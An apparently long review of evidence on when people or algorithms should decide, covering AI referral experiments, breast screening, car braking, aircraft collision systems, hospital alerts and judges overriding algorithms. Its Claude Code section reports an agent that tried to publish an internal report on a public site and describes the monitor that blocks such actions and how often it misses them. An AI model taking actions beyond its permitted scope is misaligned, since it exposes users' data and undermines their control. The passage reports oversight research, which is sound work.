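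People failed to make full use of the AI mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would add only 0.1. By contrast, radiologists in the 2023 experiment gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate their own evidence, so training that worked for one group might not help the other.

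The revised paper estimates results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would refer 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be only about 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. That is roughly one extra correct answer for every 35 referrals, compared with one for every 20 with GPT-4o. Letting people decide everything with the AI's help would reduce accuracy to 83%. These estimates assume that people would react to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

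### When confidence does not show who is right

Xu and colleagues measured the gain from referral directly and found it just as small. They tested several rules for dividing questions between people and GPT-5-mini, based on how confident each was. The best rules produced correct answers to 69.3% of 952 questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The gain was about four questions, far too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

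People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule could have gained almost nine points by referring those questions to people. The tested rules relied on confidence, which did not identify those questions, and they gave 93% to 99% of all questions to the AI.

People had little chance to improve on the AI's least confident answers either. The AI was right on fewer than four in ten of those questions, and people working alone did even worse. Many of the questions in this later study were hard for everyone, including some from graduate-level science and from Humanity's Last Exam. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, an AI that was completely unsure was right half the time, and a person with a search engine could do better. Referring a case because the aid is unsure makes sense only if the person is likely to know more.

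The kind of case might be a better guide than the AI's confidence to which cases people should decide. In tests involving deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But in one of those tests, people tended to recognise attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at technical threats. In another, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues did not test a rule based on these differences, and their participants were members of the public. Specialists might have been right on more of the questions that the AI got wrong.

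### Advice only when it is likely to help

An aid can also give advice selectively and leave every decision to a person. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. After a person made an estimate, a program trained on earlier participants' estimates predicted whether the algorithm's estimate would be better, and showed it only if so.

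| Arrangement | Average score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 |
| Advice in randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Advice in every case, after the person's estimate | 0.770 |
| Advice when the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 |
| Advice only when it really was better | 0.825 |

The program showed advice in 37% of cases and made the right choice about whether to show it in 74%. People followed selective advice 74% of the time and constant advice 31% of the time, perhaps partly because they had more reason to change their minds in the cases where the program showed advice.

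The improvement over constant advice was small, and people with selective advice still scored below the algorithm alone on this measure, which penalises large errors more heavily. They did slightly better than the algorithm on a measure that counts errors in proportion to their size. They wrongly predicted violations less often than people who always saw advice (23% against 38%), but missed more of the violations that did occur (51% against 42%). Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Selective advice also saves people no time, because they must judge every case before the program determines whether to show advice.

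### Referring part of a case

A difficult case may contain only a few difficult parts. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts to send to experts, using reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had AI models assess all ten. A statistical model then predicted each paper's average score from the AI assessments and a few human ones.

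The value of asking a person about one aspect is roughly:

(effect of the human judgement on the outcome)² × variation in that judgement that the AI cannot predict

A large gap between an AI's marks and people's marks is not enough reason to ask a person. If the AI marks every paper two points too high for clarity, a program can subtract two points. A person is more useful when the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality but people's marks vary widely.

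Predictions that combined the AI's assessments with human judgements on three aspects were about as accurate as predictions from human judgements on all ten. For GPT-5-mini, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with the combination, 0.481 with all ten human judgements alone, and about 0.70 with the AI's assessments alone. Using human judgements on the aspects where people and the AI were most likely to disagree gave worse predictions.

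The best three aspects were the same for every paper: support for the claims, originality and significance, so a fixed list would have worked as well as an adaptive rule. The result is also probably optimistic. The researchers used an AI to extract the human judgements from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers about selected aspects, and the model had to predict the scores in those same reviews. They do not claim that reviewers would save time, since a reviewer must still read the paper.

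The method never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always send such aspects to a person, regardless of the formula's result. In their data, this required one extra human judgement and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Splitting a case into parts can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had an AI break questions into parts and refer the parts it was unsure about to people. This improved people's answers about long texts but did not help them detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

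### Breast screening

The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening reported in *The Lancet* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, 52,872 women had this standard double reading, and 53,043 had AI-supported screening, in which an AI decided whether one radiologist or two should read each examination (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

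The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening round that missed them and the next one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse, and found that it was not. The lower rate does not establish that AI support was better on this outcome.

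According to epocrates, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher with AI support than with standard reading, where it was 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

The MASAI trial supports using AI to decide which examinations are worth having a second radiologist read. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test letting the AI clear anyone by itself. The AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial cannot show how much of the higher sensitivity came from that help and how much came from choosing the right examinations for two radiologists to read.

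### Agents that ask for permission

AI agents that write and run software choose many times an hour whether to act on their own or ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

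Asking a person to approve an action changes the outcome only if they refuse. At a 97% approval rate, interrupting someone 1,000 times changes at most 30 actions. Those 30 refusals could still be very valuable if they included every dangerous command, but we can't tell whether they do from the approval rate alone, just as we couldn't from Utah's acceptance rates.

To measure *f*, here the acceptance rate for dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), so *f* was 86.4%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

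Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and developers catch 13.6% of those. They would have to answer about 7,350 requests to stop one dangerous command, which at five seconds each is about ten hours of work, not counting the interruptions. Asking developers would still be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's database, but an automatic check that catches more would be better.

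Having people review the commands that the check allowed would have added little. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed, which would have raised the total number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In its earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. The company described the check as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

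A form of selective automation replaced routine approval in Claude Code. The agent reads files and edits those within the project without a check. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The check blocked this and referred the decision to the user.

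When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task instead of asking a person. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Too many questions can also lead people to turn off the safeguard. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate for individual commands. A plan concerns what the user wants done, which they usually know better than the agent does. Asking users about plans and checking commands automatically focuses their attention on the decisions they are most likely to change.

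## Warnings compared with automatic intervention in cars, aircraft and hospitals

Drivers, pilots and doctors have all used machines that only warn of a danger and versions that also act on it. Outside the laboratory, their records are the closest thing to a direct comparison between advising and automating, although the two versions usually differ in other ways too.

### Cars

A forward collision warning system uses a camera, radar or both to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, and alerts the driver when a crash is imminent. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes if the driver has not responded. Cars with automatic braking still give the warning, so studies compare a warning alone with a warning plus automatic braking.

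Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, compared cars of the same models with a warning, with a warning and braking, and with neither. In most of them the warning was a red light flashing on the windscreen, along with eight beeps or five pulses of the seat. She had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of several other makes. U.S. DOT's *Large-Scale Analysis Using Data from 13 States* (2023) summarises a larger study of vehicles from eight carmakers. The table shows how much each system reduced crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead:

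| Study | Warning alone, all crashes | Warning and braking, all crashes | Warning alone, injury crashes | Warning and braking, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors cars | 17% | 43% | 30% | 64% |
| Cicchino's earlier study | 27% | 50% | 20% | 56% |
| Eight carmakers | 16% | 49% | 19% | 53% |

Of every 100 crashes that the General Motors cars would have had with neither system, 83 still happened with a warning alone and 57 with both a warning and automatic braking. Adding braking therefore prevented about a third of the crashes that the warning did not prevent, and about half of those with injuries. These estimates are rough because the cars with braking had only 236 such crashes. Their true reduction compared with having neither system could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

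Some of the difference may come from better sensors. The cars with only a warning had a camera that could detect a vehicle up to 60 metres ahead, while the radar in the cars with automatic braking reached about 110 metres. If a car travelling at 60 mph needs 46 metres to stop, its driver has at most half a second to react to a stationary vehicle detected by the camera, and at most 2.4 seconds if the radar detects it. Some drivers with radar may therefore have stopped in time because their warning came earlier. Both systems were also optional extras, and people who paid for automatic braking may have been more careful drivers.

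Newer studies can't easily repeat the comparison, because few recent cars have only a warning. The latest large study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), is by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. The study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer of these crashes than cars without automatic braking, 55% fewer with moderate or worse injuries and 42% fewer with serious or fatal ones. The overall reduction grew from about 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

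PARTS used how often other vehicles hit a car from behind to estimate its exposure to traffic, assuming that automatic braking doesn't affect how often this happens. But a car that brakes for no reason may get hit more often. If cars with automatic braking were hit 5% more often for this reason, the true reduction would be about 46% instead of 49%. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage to support its assumption. Cicchino avoided the problem by measuring exposure as the time each car was insured, but she counted only crashes in which the car hit another vehicle. Neither study would therefore detect all the harm from unnecessary braking.

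The advantage of automatic intervention over warnings varies with the type of crash. Cicchino reports that parking sensors and a camera reduced reversing crashes by 42%, and that adding automatic braking raised the reduction to 78%. PARTS found no clear reduction in run-off-road crashes from lane-departure warnings alone, and a reduction of only 5% when the car could also steer itself back. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, points out that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and that sensors can fail to detect lane markings that are faded or covered in snow.

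Warnings can still work well when the person has time to respond. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, describes trucks that rear-ended another vehicle despite having a warning or automatic braking. Trucks with either system slowed by more than half before impact.

### Braking for no reason

Some cars have braked sharply with nothing in the way. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024) describes an investigation of nearly 3 million Hondas that followed 1,294 complaints. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also investigated about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. It had received 475 reports of unwanted emergency braking, including three crashes that injured eight people.

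If those 295,000 cars had benefited as much as the General Motors cars, automatic braking would have prevented roughly 450 more crashes a year than a warning would have. This estimate is crude, and drivers don't report every incident. But false braking would have to have caused more than 100 times as many crashes as drivers reported to cancel out the benefit.

False braking may become harder to avoid as cars have to brake at higher speeds. A US rule issued in 2024 requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). To stop for a stationary vehicle, a car must start braking hard about 0.7 seconds before it would hit if it is travelling at 25 mph, and about 1.8 seconds before at 62 mph. The driver might have changed lanes in that extra second,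 so more of the car's interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that carmakers expect the rule to cause significantly more false activations. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

The deadline for most carmakers to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule is September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) announces a proposal to move it to September 2031 and invites evidence on false braking. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points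 out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking.

But many of those systems could be far from meeting the rule. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 25 mph. NHTSA found in preliminary tests that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light.

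### Fighter aircraft and the ground

The US Air Force's F-16 had ground-collision warnings before it had a system that could intervene automatically. Warnings are of little use to a pilot who is disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. Most F-16 pilots who died in accidents had flown a working aircraft into the ground.

In 2014, the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Its software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and continually calculates whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the manoeuvre would only just clear it, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

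The designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up during an attack run could endanger them, so pilots would soon switch it off. The software waits until roughly the last second and a half in which a recovery would still work. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so not having done so is evidence that the pilot needs help. The pilot can also cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

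In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio to recover, but the student did not respond in time and the aircraft's software pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the software with saving more than ten pilots. That count has no comparison group, but an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have crashed without it.

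### Airliners on a collision course

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. Between about 15 and 35 seconds before that point, it instructs the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has about five seconds to start the manoeuvre. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

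On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller working alone at two screens noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

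The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below it. They collided because only one crew followed TCAS, and each instruction was safe only if the other crew obeyed theirs. In the 1989 model, partly following advice does harm for a different reason, which is that considering the advice takes time.

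International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, but pilots do not always comply. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied radar records from around Boston in the mid-2000s and found that only about one response in eight was as fast and strong as TCAS assumes. In about a quarter of cases, the pilot moved in the opposite direction to the instruction. Some of these pilots probably saw the other aircraft and judged the instruction unnecessary, which may have been reasonable if that aircraft was not manoeuvring too.

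Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that flies the TCAS collision-avoidance manoeuvre, first on the A380 and later on other models. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot, but the manoeuvre no longer depends on the pilot responding.

### Aborting a take-off

Inagaki's model of engine failure during take-off gives the decision to the pilot at low speed and to the computer near the decision speed, which is the highest speed at which a crew can begin to brake and still stop on the runway. This division depends on how quickly time runs out. If the decision speed is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, an engine warning at 100 knots leaves ten seconds to check whether it is genuine, but a warning at 136 knots leaves only one.

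Suppose also that one warning in ten is false and that a pilot who checks can recognise half of the false ones. An unnecessary abort counts as 1 unit of harm, and an abort that starts too late counts as 100, because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. A computer that aborts immediately at every warning causes an average of 0.1 units of harm per warning. The pilot causes an average of 0.05 units plus 100 times the probability of a late abort. By the expected-value criterion, the pilot should decide only if fewer than one warning in 2,000 leads to a late abort. Pilots might achieve that at 100 knots but are very unlikely to at 136 knots.

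In airliners, the captain still makes this decision. Designers address part of the problem by suppressing many minor warnings at high speed, when the captain has no time to weigh them.

### Hospitals and the hard stop

When a doctor orders a medicine, prescribing software can check it against the patient's other medicines and warn of a dangerous combination. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. According to PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), they are especially likely to ignore warnings that seem clinically unimportant. Many overrides are therefore probably correct, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

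Two hospitals in Philadelphia tried an alert that doctors could not simply dismiss. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, having first published it with their colleagues in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

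From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert, which blocked the order, or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned about the risk. Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

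The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they did not reorder it within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. Some pharmacists may have called after those ten minutes, so the usual practice may have worked better than the 13.5% suggests. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

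The hospital's ethics board at first doubted whether it was right to deny the alert to half the clinicians, because the alert seemed so certain to help. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because of four patients in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

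The trial therefore showed that a hard stop can delay necessary treatment, but not that this one did more harm than good. The alert delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it. If a delay were as bad as a serious bleed, the alert would have been worthwhile only if it prevented more than four bleeds in that group. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the balance is unclear, because measuring the harm caused by the drug combination would require a further review of medical records.

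The board judged the alert by its visible harm. A regulator who judged automatic braking that way might have banned it after the three Honda crashes, because nobody can identify the drivers it saved. But the board had a safer alternative in the pharmacists' calls, while a driver about to crash has nothing comparable.

### Why braking succeeded where the hard stop failed

| | Time to respond | What the person may know that the machine does not | False alarms | How long a wrong action lasts |
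|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | A few seconds at most | They are about to steer away | Rare, but some have caused crashes | Usually a second or two |
| F-16 recovery | About 1.5 seconds | Very little, if they have not already pulled up | Very rare by design | A few seconds |
| Hard stop | Minutes or hours | The patient urgently needs the drug | Unknown | Up to three days in the trial |

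The hospital software correctly identified the two drugs as dangerous together, but it could not determine whether a particular patient needed both anyway, which a doctor might know. There was also time to find out, whereas a car that waits for its driver's consent may hit the vehicle ahead.

The systems also responded differently to the person's behaviour. A driver who has not braked, or a pilot who has not pulled up, has probably not noticed the danger, so their inaction is a good reason for the machine to act. A doctor who still wants the drug after reading a warning has given some evidence that the patient needs it, though this evidence is weak because doctors dismiss so many alerts. The software made these doctors telephone someone.

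False braking can cause a crash before anyone can correct it, but otherwise the driver regains control almost immediately. A blocked prescription is easy to restart, but the block lasts until somebody notices that the patient has gone without treatment. If the software had alerted a pharmacist whenever it blocked an order, the delays might have lasted hours instead of days. According to Penn Medicine, after the trial a pharmacist called whenever both drugs were ordered to decide whether the prescription should change.

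## When judges, managers and caseworkers override an algorithm

Many employers and public agencies give professionals an algorithm's recommendation and let them reject it. Researchers have used records of these decisions to study whether overrides help when real jobs, money and liberty depend on them. This is harder than in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every case. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court never sees whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial if released.

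### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was costly because the typical worker spent the first weeks in paid training and left after about 99 days. The firms began using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Human-resources managers saw the ratings but could still hire the applicants they preferred. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

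For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring that yellow applicant over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. The maximum is 20, from hiring four yellows over all five greens, so the exception rate is 2/20, or 10%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

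Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, hires stayed for about 6% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26% where the exception rate was average, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

A high exception rate does not prove poor judgement, because the green applicants may have been unusually weak that month or may have turned the job down. The researchers could not see who had turned a job down, because their data did not include offers. They therefore compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and checked that the result held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

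They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the 4% difference could have been due to chance.

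These results support limiting exceptions, especially for the managers who make them most often. They do not show that a firm should ban all exceptions, because the study mainly compares managers who made many with managers who made fewer. Some managers may have known things about applicants that the test missed.

### Bail judges

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for algorithms in bail decisions in 2018. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut misconduct by defendants awaiting trial in New York City by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing misconduct. That study compared an algorithm with judges who had not seen its predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who do see a recommendation improve on it.

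One study covered nearly 38,000 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended jail in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree with its assessment of who is dangerous, or because they want to release more people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate among the 80% with the lowest algorithm scores.

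Some of the 80% of defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if freed. The court assigned judges almost at random among cases in the same shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would happen if every defendant in the group went free.

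At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

Among the 83% of defendants who were released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. For that to be true, the jailed defendants would need to have a misconduct rate of only about 9%, which would mean the judges were jailing people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot. The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed either the best or the worst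 about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. Experience, politics and legal training did not distinguish them either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

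The difference between judges appears to last, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (correlation 0.64). A court could therefore in principle give more discretion to judges with good records. But even with several hundred cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to sort them reliably into groups.

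Judges may also accept or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* describes a natural experiment in which recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, find it easier to release someone if an official algorithm would share the blame for a later crime.

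### Retail buyers and salespeople

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran an experiment at a car parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, 2020).

The loss came from mature and declining products. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, probably because a new product's short sales history gives the tool little to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers want it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, supports this explanation. Managers there improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain.

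The same managers could make forecasts worse when other people pressured them. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests changing contracts so that everyone involved in a forecast has similar incentives, for instance by selling on consignment. A supplier who gets paid only when goods sell has less reason to press for an optimistic forecast.

Retailers also keep people in charge of prices because software can make huge errors. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automated pricing listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny and cost small vendors up to £100,000. A person would spot such prices at once, but a rule requiring approval for any price change of more than, say, half would also catch them. The risk of such errors is therefore a reason to have someone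 approve extreme prices, but not to let staff adjust ordinary ones.

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2024), Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer studied a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. They built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices, then showed salespeople the price from their own model for some quotes. Profits on those quotes rose by as much as 10%. The models had no information that the salespeople lacked, so the gain probably came from applying each person's policy more consistently, as with the statistical rules in Meehl's review.

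The researchers then estimated that the models alone would do better than the salespeople on most quotes but worse on unusual or complex ones. They also estimated that profits would be higher under a hybrid, in which software chose who should price each quote, than with either the models or the salespeople alone. The 10% gain comes from a field experiment, but the hybrid's advantage is an estimate based on past sales, so the company would still have to test it.

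### What professionals know that the software does not

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score that software calculates from county records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that a fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners had unknowingly seen some wrong scores. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

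The screeners could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. The finding is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction without being warned. It does not show that they improve on the software when it works properly. The study also measured only whether screeners followed wrong scores, not what happened to the children. The county could also have caught this fault by regularly recalculating a sample of scores.

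College advisers may have even more information that software lacks, because they talk to students about their lives. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. The university randomly assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the programme group's graduation rate was 7% higher. But none of the ten other institutions in the trial had a significant benefit, so the software alone is very unlikely to explain the result.

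Advisers recorded 5,269 meetings, chose from a list of 20 possible interventions and often added notes. The researchers looked for interventions that were related to students' later grades or persistence even among students who looked the same in the administrative data. They found five, and estimated that advisers had plausibly targeted about two thirds of all the interventions using information unavailable to an algorithm. In their notes, advisers mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

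Schechtman and colleagues proved that comparing the later grades of students an adviser sent to tutoring with those of other students with the same records cannot, by itself, establish expert targeting. If the tutored students get lower grades, the adviser may have noticed that they were struggling, or the tutoring may have done them no good. If they get higher grades, the adviser may have chosen well, or the tutoring may help anyone. The study also can't give an override rate, because the software's past risk scores were unavailable.

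Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

### Comparing decisions when half the outcomes are missing

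An organisation can compare decisions made with and without advice by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant without a deposit, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

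The missing outcomes seem to rule out a comparison, because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment solves much of the problem. Take an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, later misconduct | 120 | 130 |
| Released, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail required | 280 | 250 |

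Cases were assigned to the two groups at random, so both should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Judges with the recommendation released 20 more of these people, so they must have required unnecessary bail from 20 fewer. They also made the opposite error 10 more times, releasing people who went on to commit misconduct. If the two errors are equally bad, the recommendation improved the judges' decisions, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

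In the real trial, showing judges the algorithm's recommendation made little difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data on 1,891 first arrests and found that judges disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases when they could not see its recommendation and in 24% when they could. The share of correct decisions did not change detectably.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, but the researchers could still partly assess how it would have done, because they knew its recommendation in every case. These are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see it:

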